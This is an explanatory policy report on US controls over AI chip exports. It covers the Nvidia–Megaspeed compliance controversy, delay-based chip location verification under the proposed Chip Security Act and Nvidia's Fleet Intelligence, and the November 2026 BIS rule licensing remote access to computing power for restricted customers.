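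It is unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export compliance. According to Cyprus Mail's *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (2026), Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Jensen Huang had named Teter and that Teter had said it wasn't really him. Meeks concluded that Nvidia "had no real person in charge". This is a lawmaker's account of closed interviews, and The Korea Times' *Nvidia's top lawyer faces Congress after CEO shifts scrutiny onto him* (2026) reports that compliance came under Teter. If the chief executive and the general counsel each thought the other was in charge, nobody senior may have felt obliged to ask why a customer on the "no sell" list was still receiving chips.

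Jensen Huang's affair with Alice Huang became public in the autumn of 2026. He ran Nvidia, which was supposed to check her company, Megaspeed. The affair also made Nvidia's contact with the investigators look worse. In late summer 2025, Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, called Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, to ask about the Megaspeed investigation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s top lawyer Tim Teter heads into lawmakers’ grilling on compliance*. Some Justice Department officials worried that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had "tainted" the case. Commerce says Kessler never ordered anyone to share information with Nvidia. Nvidia says Teter did not know of the affair and the company wanted to help. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

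A supplier has to talk to investigators because it holds records they need. But it also has an interest in what they find, which is a reason to compare its figures with customs data instead of relying on them alone. Nvidia also had an interest in how much it would have to find out about its customers in future. Semafor reported that in January 2026, when officials were drafting the conditions for H200 sales to China, Teter said a requirement to identify cloud customers before shipping would be a deal-killer.

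The Senate committee also wants to know how the Commerce Department handled the case. It has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17. Nvidia has promised to keep inspecting customers' sites and to require some data centers outside the United States to use software that reports where their chips are.

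## Checking where a chip is: the Chip Security Act and Fleet Intelligence

The officials who visited Megaspeed in Singapore could not count servers in Malaysia. If chips could regularly prove their location over the internet, an exporter or a government could check thousands of machines without sending anyone. By early December 2026, Congress was close to requiring location checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software could already do this.

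### Timing a signed reply

Satellite navigation works badly for locating AI chips. GPS signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and a smuggler can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early comparison of location methods, found it more promising to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

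The method needs a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be in Johor, just across the strait. The server sends the chip a long random number and starts a timer. The chip signs the number with a secret key built in by the manufacturer and sends the signature back. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip. Nobody could have prepared the signature before the random number arrived, so a valid one shows that whatever holds the chip's key replied within the measured time. An ordinary internet ping lacks this protection, so a cheat can shorten the measured delay by answering early or having a nearer machine answer.

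Modern AI chips can already attest to their identity this way. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

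A reply after 5 milliseconds means the chip is within 500 km of the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a Singapore server through fibre in under 26 milliseconds. The real time would be longer, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the signing add delays.

A cheat can add delay but can't remove it. If the owner of a chip in Johor held back each answer for 25 milliseconds, the chip would look as if it might be in Shenzhen, which would only prompt an inspection. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, its owner would need a signal that travels faster than light does in fibre.

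Such signals exist, up to a point. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a perfectly straight radio link could in theory carry the exchange between Singapore and Shenzhen in about 17 milliseconds. A cautious regulator would calculate with the higher speed:

| Round trip | Farthest through fibre | Farthest at light's speed in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
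| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 17.3 ms | 1,730 km | 2,600 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Even at the higher speed, a 5-millisecond reply to Singapore rules out Shenzhen by a wide margin.

### Borders, slow networks and stolen keys

The measurement gives only a maximum distance, so it is much better at ruling out locations than at pinpointing the chip. A 1-millisecond reply to Singapore could come from a data center in Johor or from one on the Indonesian island of Batam. Additional landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within the maximum distance measured from each one. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by supporters of the method at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes using a dozen or more landmarks.

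Confirming that a chip is in Taiwan is harder than confirming that one is in Singapore, because the Chinese city of Fuzhou is only about 250 km from Taipei. A server in Taipei can rule out Fuzhou only if the chip's reply arrives in less than 2.5 milliseconds, or 1.7 milliseconds if the signal could travel at the speed of radio. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the estimated distance, so if signing the reply took 3 milliseconds, even a chip in the next room would fail the test.

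Ordinary network delays can also make the distance estimate useless. *AI Compute Governance*, a set of exercises for readers, includes ping times measured from the Fraser Valley in British Columbia in September 2024. Amazon's cloud replied several times faster than Microsoft's, and the distance calculated for Microsoft's reached across the Pacific. The formula appears to use the whole round trip instead of half, which would double the distances, but the difference between the two clouds remains. A regulator would need landmarks with good connections close to where buyers install chips.

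The test shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If someone extracts the key from a chip in Shenzhen and copies it to a cheap computer in Johor, the Singapore server gets a valid signature within a millisecond or so and records the chip as being in Malaysia. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that people with physical access to a chip, as smugglers have, might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Those tests were too small to show whether the method could tell one chip from millions of others.

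Stealing keys may still be too much work for most smugglers. If a skilled technician needs a day to extract the keys from each chip, 50,000 chips would take 50,000 days. But a flaw that let software read the keys would remove that protection from every affected chip.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

In 2025 BIS made one kind of authorisation for foreign data centers conditional on proof that chips had stayed in the approved country, and named delay-based checks as a possible method, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would apply such a requirement much more widely. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

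*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) set out a detailed version that August. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require every covered chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that permits location checks before the chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The requirement would cover the AI chips and servers that BIS already controls, except those not marketed for AI data centers.

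The amendment accepts several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular certification by an American company, or its subsidiary, that all the chips are accounted for, if it can show that it keeps continuous and secure control of them
- a signed reply to a landmark server, as described above
- any other method that the Commerce Secretary finds can establish location with "significant confidence"

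An exporter could therefore comply without changing the chip. This makes the bill workable for data centers without an internet connection, but it also lets exporters keep using audits, which failed at Keelung and allegedly at Super Micro. Certification seems safer because it is open only to companies that run the machines themselves, such as an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia.

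Anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would have to tell BIS promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering. The department could also set up the country's first register of each chip's location and current user.

The bill would have done less about the chips in the Houston case. Alan Hao Hsu bought them in North Carolina, and the location duty begins only when someone exports a chip. The duty to report would not have applied to him either, because he had no licence. A chipmaker could close part of this gap by building the check into every chip it sells, including those for American customers, but the amendment does not require this.

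### How the bill changed

The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft from July 2025, prints old and new wording side by side. Together with Huizenga's amendment six weeks later, it shows how the sponsors softened the bill:

| | Older wording | August 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days | One year |
| Duty | Chips "outfitted with" a mechanism | Chips "secured by" a mechanism |
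| Methods the department must study | Include checks on workloads and ways to alter illegally acquired chips | Include neither |

The change from "outfitted with" to "secured by" matters because the new wording can cover audits, which can't be fitted to a chip. By dropping the two studies, the sponsors moved the bill away from what chips compute and from disabling them. The August text was still unfinished. It gave the department two years to assess possible improvements but required a report on the results after one. It also contained an unresolved question about what record exporters were supposed to help maintain.

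The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate doesn't mention visits to sites where a check has failed. This could become a problem, because BIS has only one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

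Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for decades. By November the Senate's version included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The House-passed version had no comparable chip provisions, as Kasanmascheff (2026) notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, so negotiators from the two chambers had to resolve the difference.

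They appear to have done so on December 3, when Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it. People who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that his was the last approval needed and that the bill had changed little. Eastland describes the requirement as a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", so exporters will probably still be able to choose an audit. As of December 4, the negotiators had not published the final text, and the Act was not yet law. If it passes in December with a one-year deadline, the department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

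### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, mainly as a maintenance tool. Nvidia (2026) describes a small program, or agent, that the customer installs on each server to send readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The readings include each chip's power use, temperature, workload level, memory traffic and errors, as well as the versions of its drivers and firmware (the basic software built into the hardware). An operator can use them to find an overheating rack or a chip that is about to fail.

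The software estimates a chip's location by measuring communication delays with Nvidia's servers, a company official said in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on a report in The Register, adds that a certificate built into the chip signs the readings, including the network delay, before they go to Nvidia for checking.

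The signature may be missing on older chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, and with the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but offers signed attestation only on the newer two generations. Without a signature, any computer running an altered copy of the agent could send a false reading, and Nvidia has published the agent's code. The H100 demonstration suggests that the chips themselves can do more, so Nvidia might be able to fix this with software.

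Using the tool was at first voluntary, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. In early November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia began requiring it of Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official cloud partners. On November 30 it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the rule applies to "some" overseas providers. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress*, reports that customers can use the records to prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS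 audits.

Nvidia has given no timetable, according to TecnoAndroid, and has not specified a penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But it could threaten to withhold its next chips, and a neocloud that can't get them will struggle to compete.

The tool covered more than 100,000 data-center chips by the end of November. Megaspeed had bought nearly 150,000. Based on Epoch AI's figures, the world has about 22 million H100-equivalents. Even if all 100,000 covered chips were B200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of that total. Nvidia hasn't said how many of the covered chips are in the countries that smugglers use.

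The new rule would cover a cloud company like Megaspeed, but it might not cover a drug company like Shreya, which sent servers to Russia, or a buyer that claims to want servers for its own use. Those buyers would face a location check only if Congress or BIS imposed one on exporters generally.

### When a chip stops answering

A smuggler who installs a chip in Shenzhen has no reason to run Nvidia's agent or let the chip respond to a server in Singapore. The likely sign of smuggling is therefore a chip that doesn't respond, and the check will seldom reveal where a missing chip has gone. Regulators could use location data to find stolen chips, as IAPS suggested, only if the new owner connects the chips to the system.

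Chips can also fail to respond for ordinary reasons, such as a fault, a lost connection, or storage in a warehouse while the buyer waits for electricity. Avellar notes that delay measurements give little information before buyers deploy the chips, and most of the alleged smuggling in the Super Micro and Keelung cases took place at that stage. An exporter would need to set a deadline for every delivered chip's first response. Otherwise a buyer could say for months that its servers were still in their boxes.

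Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of 200 buyers smuggle their chips and all 10 go silent, while a tenth of the 190 honest buyers also have a long interruption. BIS would then see 29 silent buyers, of whom 10, or 34%, are smugglers. Silence would therefore be far too weak as evidence for a prosecution, but inspectors who visited silent buyers would find smugglers about seven times as often as inspectors who chose buyers at random, who would find one on 5% of visits. Avellar recommends using the check in roughly this way, with an anomaly leading to a video tour or a site visit.

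Huizenga's amendment leaves open whether an exporter must report a chip that stops responding. It requires a report when there is credible information that a chip is in the wrong place or that someone has tried to disable its location check, and an unexplained loss of contact might not count as either. BIS could settle this in its regulations, for example by treating a chip that has not responded for 30 days as missing until the buyer shows otherwise.

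### Who checks Nvidia

Nvidia makes the chips, issues their certificates, runs the servers that time the replies, and earns its money from the customers being checked. Outsiders can read the agent's code to see what it collects, but the code doesn't show what happens inside Nvidia's cloud service.

In autumn 2026 Jensen Huang said of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one," according to Tom's Hardware. Yet Nvidia's count was about 50,000 chips short of Megaspeed's reported imports. Location checks could leave a similar gap, because a chip that nobody enrolled will not be listed as failing to report.

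BIS could check some of this itself. Anyone with the public certificate can verify a chip's signature, so BIS could confirm a chip's identity without relying on Nvidia. The timing is only as trustworthy as the server that measured it, so BIS has reason to run a few landmark servers itself or have an independent auditor run them. Avellar suggests that BIS accredit such auditors, although no accreditation system exists yet. BIS would also need complete sales lists from the server makers to compare with the chips that respond.

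For now, the arrangement relies heavily on customers' cooperation. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from everyone who uses the software. If a customer can choose which records to show an auditor, it can leave out the records of servers it has sold.

### Backdoors, remote shutdown and lost sales

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill, saying its requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but put nothing in writing, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, and Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so his account alone is weak evidence. Nvidia's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds is better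 evidence, because the company is unlikely to require software it thinks can't work. The industry's objection still has some merit, because nobody has publicly tested the system against a well-funded smuggler.

Nvidia's more serious objection was about security. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and Nvidia argued that hackers would find and use it. This is a good argument against secret access, but a signed reply to a landmark involves none. The chip signs a number, using a function it already has, and gives the landmark no control over the chip. The agent carries some risk, as does any program that runs on every server and sends data to an outside company. An attacker who broke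 into Nvidia's service might learn where large clusters are and how busy they are. The August amendment would require the Commerce Department to study whether further mechanisms would create new weaknesses.

A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence can't do this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, claims in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. That overstates the August text, which provides only that nothing in the Act requires the department to demand a mechanism that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The clause doesn't ban either mechanism or limit powers the department may have under other laws.

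Buyers have some reason to fear that location checks could later lead to remote control. Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips should need a licence to operate and have to verify it before connecting. IAPS also foresaw that regulators might one day slow or lock chips in restricted places. The appeal is that a chip in Shenzhen that could not renew its licence would be worth much less to a smuggler, while one that merely stops reporting its location works as well as before. But the same mechanism could shut down legitimate data centers if it failed or if someone stole the keys that control it. Foreign customers would also depend on Washington's continued goodwill. These dangers don't justify rejecting simple location checks, but they are a strong reason to put an actual ban on remote shutdown in the law.

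Some customers might prefer chips that don't report to an American company. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so any lost sales would be mainly in other countries. The bill's supporters say better checks would let the United States approve larger shipments to friendly countries faster. The August amendment calls for faster licensing of chips with improved mechanisms. It also lets the Commerce Secretary waive the requirements if foreign chips become plentiful enough to defeat the requirements' purpose, but the Secretary must first try to bring those chips under American controls. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* predicts new compliance costs for Nvidia. The Congressional Budget Office's figures don't show how large these would be, because the office doesn't count the conditions of an export licence as a cost imposed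 by the bill.

In 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States access to secure systems, and Nvidia denied that they could. Security specialists told TRT World that a location check need not weaken a chip or expose a customer's data. This is convincing for a check that returns only a signed reply, which reveals little beyond the chip's identity and approximate distance, but less convincing for Fleet Intelligence, which also reports how heavily each chip is used. A Chinese company that buys H200s under a licence may refuse to send such readings to California, or its government may forbid it. BIS would then have to rely on audits or on its own visits in China, which it has often failed to follow up.

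## Checking who rents computing power: the US rule of November 2026

A signed reply from a chip in Johor can show that the chip has not gone to Shenzhen, but not whether a Shenzhen company is renting it. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required a licence when a foreign data center supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS expects chip sellers to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns those customers. A data center that takes on a restricted customer later may need its own licence.

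### How renting escaped the controls

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The end of the AI Diffusion Rule left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied, but BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026). However, a company that rents chips doesn't have them delivered, so customs officers have no shipment to inspect.

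As controls on China tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of the most advanced American AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article accepts that some of these chips probably went on to China, but asks why anyone would smuggle them when renting computing power appeared to be legal. Two plausible reasons are that a company wants to keep its data at home or doesn't trust a foreign provider with its models. If Epoch AI's estimates of smuggling are even roughly right, renting was never a complete substitute for owning chips.

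### Three earlier attempts

Banks have long had to establish who their customers are. In October 2023 the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in their paper *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would identify the customers who used the most computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's use and cut off access at any time, which nobody can do once a chip has reached its buyer.

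The Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule had not taken effect by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting duty.

Congress took a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear power over remote access to controlled technology. Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access, China's overseas compute plans* that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had still not become law when BIS acted in November.

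### The licence duty

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained its reasons for the new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in the preamble. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once, but the public can comment until January 19, 2027. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The central provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a company to get a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if it knows that they are going to a data center that provides or will provide more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" to restricted customers. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP values. Restricted customers are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. BIS will review applications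 case by case.

The duty depends on where the customer is headquartered, and the data center can be in any foreign country. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, CyberScoop's summary of Johnson (2026), instead describes the data centers as being in arms-embargoed nations. A data center in Norway has the same duty regarding its Chinese tenants as one in Malaysia. The National Law Review points out that the provision does not cover data centers inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. The Commerce proposal of 2024 would have covered American providers, so the two measures would have complemented each other.

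An operator can't escape the limit by spreading one customer's chips over several of its own buildings, because the total includes chips in "linked data centers". These are sites connected, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing they supply to restricted customers from the rest.

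The duty also covers indirect access. Suppose a data center rents servers to a Korean company that uses them to train a model for a Chinese company. The Korean company is not a restricted customer, but BIS counts the arrangement as providing computing power "for" the Chinese company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), BIS takes the same view if the Korean company only helps with the training or supplies the Chinese company with a model. The category of companies that supply models could be very wide, because many software companies supply AI models to customers in China.

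The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose the products or posts each user sees. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A system qualifies only if it is designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest things. A system that generates new content does not qualify, according to WilmerHale, and the exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS.

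Data centers that were already serving restricted customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application will not be enough. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions", which presumably means they could lose access to new American chips. This part of the rule applies to a "significant volume" of computing power, a term BIS does not define. WilmerHale thinks BIS means the same 12,000,000 limit.

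### Five countries with extra licence duties

BIS also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use, because it sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved companies, but BIS's summary names only the other five. BIS will consider how well the country controls exports and cooperates with American investigators when it decides on an application. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

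Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence, provided the supplier reports to BIS every month. The report includes the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). These reports should give BIS an ongoing record of the American-owned chips entering these countries, which it could compare with customs data.

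The duty under section 744.24 also applies to American-owned companies. An American cloud company can import H100s into Johor without a licence if its supplier files the reports, but it needs a licence to rent H100s totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP to a Chinese company.

### How much hardware is 12,000,000 TPP?

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, or 15,832 on the National Law Review's more exact figure. The limit therefore corresponds to

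12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

or 95 servers with eight chips each. For a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, the sum starts with the published speed of about 4,500 trillion operations per second on dense 8-bit numbers. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 36,000, and

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333.3

so the 334th chip exceeds the limit. The National Law Review made similar estimates for other chips:

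| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Small differences in a chip's rated speed can determine whether an operator needs a licence. At a TPP of 54,000 per chip, three of Nvidia's GB300 racks, with 72 chips each, have a total TPP of about 11.7 million, which is within the limit. But Nvidia has advertised up to 15,000 trillion operations per second on dense 4-bit numbers for these chips. That gives a TPP of 60,000 per chip and almost 13 million for three racks, which would require a licence.

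The limit is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts. A restricted customer can exceed the new limit with 95 H100 servers, which draw roughly one megawatt before cooling and could fit in part of a data center too small to meet that threshold.

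The limit is a much greater obstacle to training the largest models than to using them. A company that stays just below it, with 757 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, would need nearly 13 months to train a model that reaches the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That is probably too slow for a company competing to build leading models. But the same chips could run more than 90 copies of a trillion-parameter model at once.

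The limit appears to apply to the number of chips a customer can use, regardless of how long it uses them. On that reading, a supplier needs a licence to rent 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company for one day but not to rent 700 to one for a year, even though the longer rental provides more than 120 times as much computing.

BIS has also not made clear whether operators must add up the computing power of separate restricted customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s in the same building, each has about 7.9 million TPP, and together they have about 15.8 million. A cautious operator would add them up and might turn away the second customer.

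### One order, from enquiry to delivery

Suppose a data-center company in Osaka orders 200 servers from an American manufacturer, containing 1,600 H100 chips with a combined TPP of about 25 million. Japan is not one of the five countries with extra duties, so the manufacturer needs a licence only if it knows that enough of this computing power will go to restricted customers. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller can't protect itself by avoiding the question.

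The manufacturer first asks Osaka for evidence of its know-your-customer checks. Under a note to section 744.24, the manufacturer has to obtain enough information about these checks to show BIS if necessary. This must include whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers, so a list of company names is not enough.

The Osaka operator replies that a Japanese carmaker will rent 60 of the servers and a start-up registered in Singapore will rent 120. The start-up's servers contain 960 chips, with a total of about 15.2 million TPP. A holding company in the British Virgin Islands owns the start-up, and the holding company's parent is headquartered in Hangzhou. The manufacturer now knows that the order exceeds the limit and must apply for a licence before shipping.

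If Osaka had refused to identify the start-up's owners, perhaps because its contract promised confidentiality, or had not known who they were, that would have been a red flag. BIS then presumes that the manufacturer has knowledge of a prohibited use, unless the manufacturer resolves the red flag before going ahead. It might do so by finding the ownership records itself or getting them from the start-up. If it ships without an answer, it risks BIS treating the sale as a violation.

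The start-up might instead belong to Singaporeans and train models for a client in Hangzhou. To discover this, the manufacturer needs to know about the start-up's client, who is three steps down the chain of customers. The Osaka operator could add a clause to its rental contract requiring tenants to disclose such work, but many existing contracts lack one, and a tenant may have promised its client secrecy.

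Suppose all the answers are satisfactory and the manufacturer ships the servers without a licence. It must tell Osaka that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission and that Osaka must follow BIS's guidance on checking customers. If the carmaker leaves a year later and a Chinese company takes over enough of the servers to exceed the limit, Osaka must get a licence, and the manufacturer may never learn of the change. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within Japan, even though the servers haven't moved.

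### Owners, tenants and paperwork

These checks are most likely to work when a large Chinese company rents openly, through a subsidiary whose ownership is on the public record. Before November 2026 such a company had little reason to hide its ownership, and honest suppliers can now identify it by searching company registers. These rentals may make up a large part of the market, given how much of Johor's capacity Chinese companies lease.

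A company could hide behind a shell company whose local director holds the shares for someone else. The register would then name the correct legal owner without showing who makes the decisions. A search of Megaspeed's filings would probably have missed Alice Huang in a similar way.

BIS requires records of control as well as ownership because it wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spinoffs, according to the National Law Review. But the licence duty depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. A Chinese investor with 30% of the shares and a veto over major decisions might control a company without being its parent in the usual sense. Holland & Knight think BIS may be adopting a broader meaning of "ultimate parent" that includes control. A lender can also have great influence without owning any shares, as Alibaba's Apex may have had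 over Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

A Chinese company could avoid the licence requirement more easily by splitting its order than by hiding its ownership. It could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, for a total of 7,500, while every provider stayed below the limit. Each provider could check the company's ownership perfectly and still find no reason to apply for a licence. The rule does not appear to make anyone responsible for adding up the ten contracts.

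The company would still have difficulty training one large model across ten distant sites, but it could use the chips for inference fairly easily. If its engineers connected the sites with their own software, the sites might legally count as "linked data centers". But a seller needs a licence only if it has knowledge, and each of the ten providers might not know that the other nine existed.

Nearly all the evidence comes from the data center, which loses rent if it turns a customer away. The presumption of knowledge gives the data center a strong reason to supply documents, because it may not get its chips without them, but does much less to ensure that the documents are true. Anyone who can fake a lease, as prosecutors allege happened in the Super Micro case, could also fake a customer list. A manufacturer that received complete and plausible records would have a good defence if they turned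 out to be false, unless there were other warning signs.

BIS can ask for the records, but it does not appear to receive regular lists of who is renting what. An investigator would therefore need a reason to single out a data center. They could then compare its rental contracts with bank payments, which are harder to fake.

For most customers, the limit is the same whatever the computing is used for. A Chinese university hospital and a Chinese weapons laboratory would exceed it at the same number of chips, although BIS might treat their licence applications very differently. Purpose does matter for recommender systems and for companies that train models on a restricted company's behalf, and in these cases the operator relies heavily on what the customer declares. A social media company could truthfully declare that it uses 2,000 chips to rank videos, then start training a language model on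 them at night, and the operator would see busy chips in both cases.

### BIS reinterprets the 2023 rule

In the preamble, BIS maintains that its 2023 controls always covered exports to a data center where a company headquartered in a restricted country was the exclusive or primary remote user, which BIS defines as using more than 50% of the computing power. The controls applied to exports "for an entity" headquartered in such a country, and most of the industry understood this to mean companies that bought or received chips. BIS's claim about past exports may worry companies more than the new duty.

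This older duty has no minimum size, so on BIS's reading it can apply where the new one does not. A data center that rents out 60 of its 100 H100s to a Chinese company is far below 12,000,000 TPP, but that company uses 60% of the computing power, so the older duty can apply. Another company that rents 5,000 of a supplier's 20,000 H100s uses only 25%, so the supplier needs a licence under the new section instead.

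BIS advises companies that have violated the older requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Those claims fit poorly with BIS's widely cited advice that cloud services fell outside the export regulations. BIS could reply that this advice concerned the cloud service, not the export of the chips used to provide it. That distinction is logical, but it would have been more persuasive if BIS had made it in 2023.

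A criminal case based on the new reading would be difficult, since prosecutors have to prove a wilful violation and a defendant could point to that advice. Civil penalties don't require proof of wilfulness. A company that built a data center in 2024 mainly for Chinese tenants must therefore either confess to something it believed was legal or hope that BIS does not investigate.

### Objections and the government's case

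The dispute over BIS's authority is about whether it is regulating a product or a service. The 2018 export control law gives BIS power over the export, re-export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend that power to a service that foreign companies provide from their own buildings. BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security Act also weakens its position.

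The government's answer is in the rule's wording. Section 744.24 applies to chips and servers, and export regulations already treat a change in a product's use within a foreign country as a transfer. On this view, BIS is enforcing a condition on American hardware, much as it might forbid the buyer of a machine tool to make missile parts with it. This argument is strong for a new sale to a data center with Chinese tenants, but weaker when an operator that has owned its chips for years signs a new rental contract. Companies may struggle to challenge the argument in court, because Congress exempted BIS's export control decisions from most of the usual judicial review of agency rules.

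Law firms whose clients have to comply have raised practical objections. Operators must calculate aggregate TPP across all their customers and sites, and many lack the contractual right to ask a tenant whom it serves. Operators can't avoid the duty by putting Nvidia's chips in a foreign-made server, because BIS has ruled out the usual allowance for products with a small share of American parts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns of interrupted services and lost revenue, and considers 90 days a short time to obtain a licence under a provision with undefined terms. BIS already struggles with its workload, so an operator could apply promptly and still miss the February deadline.

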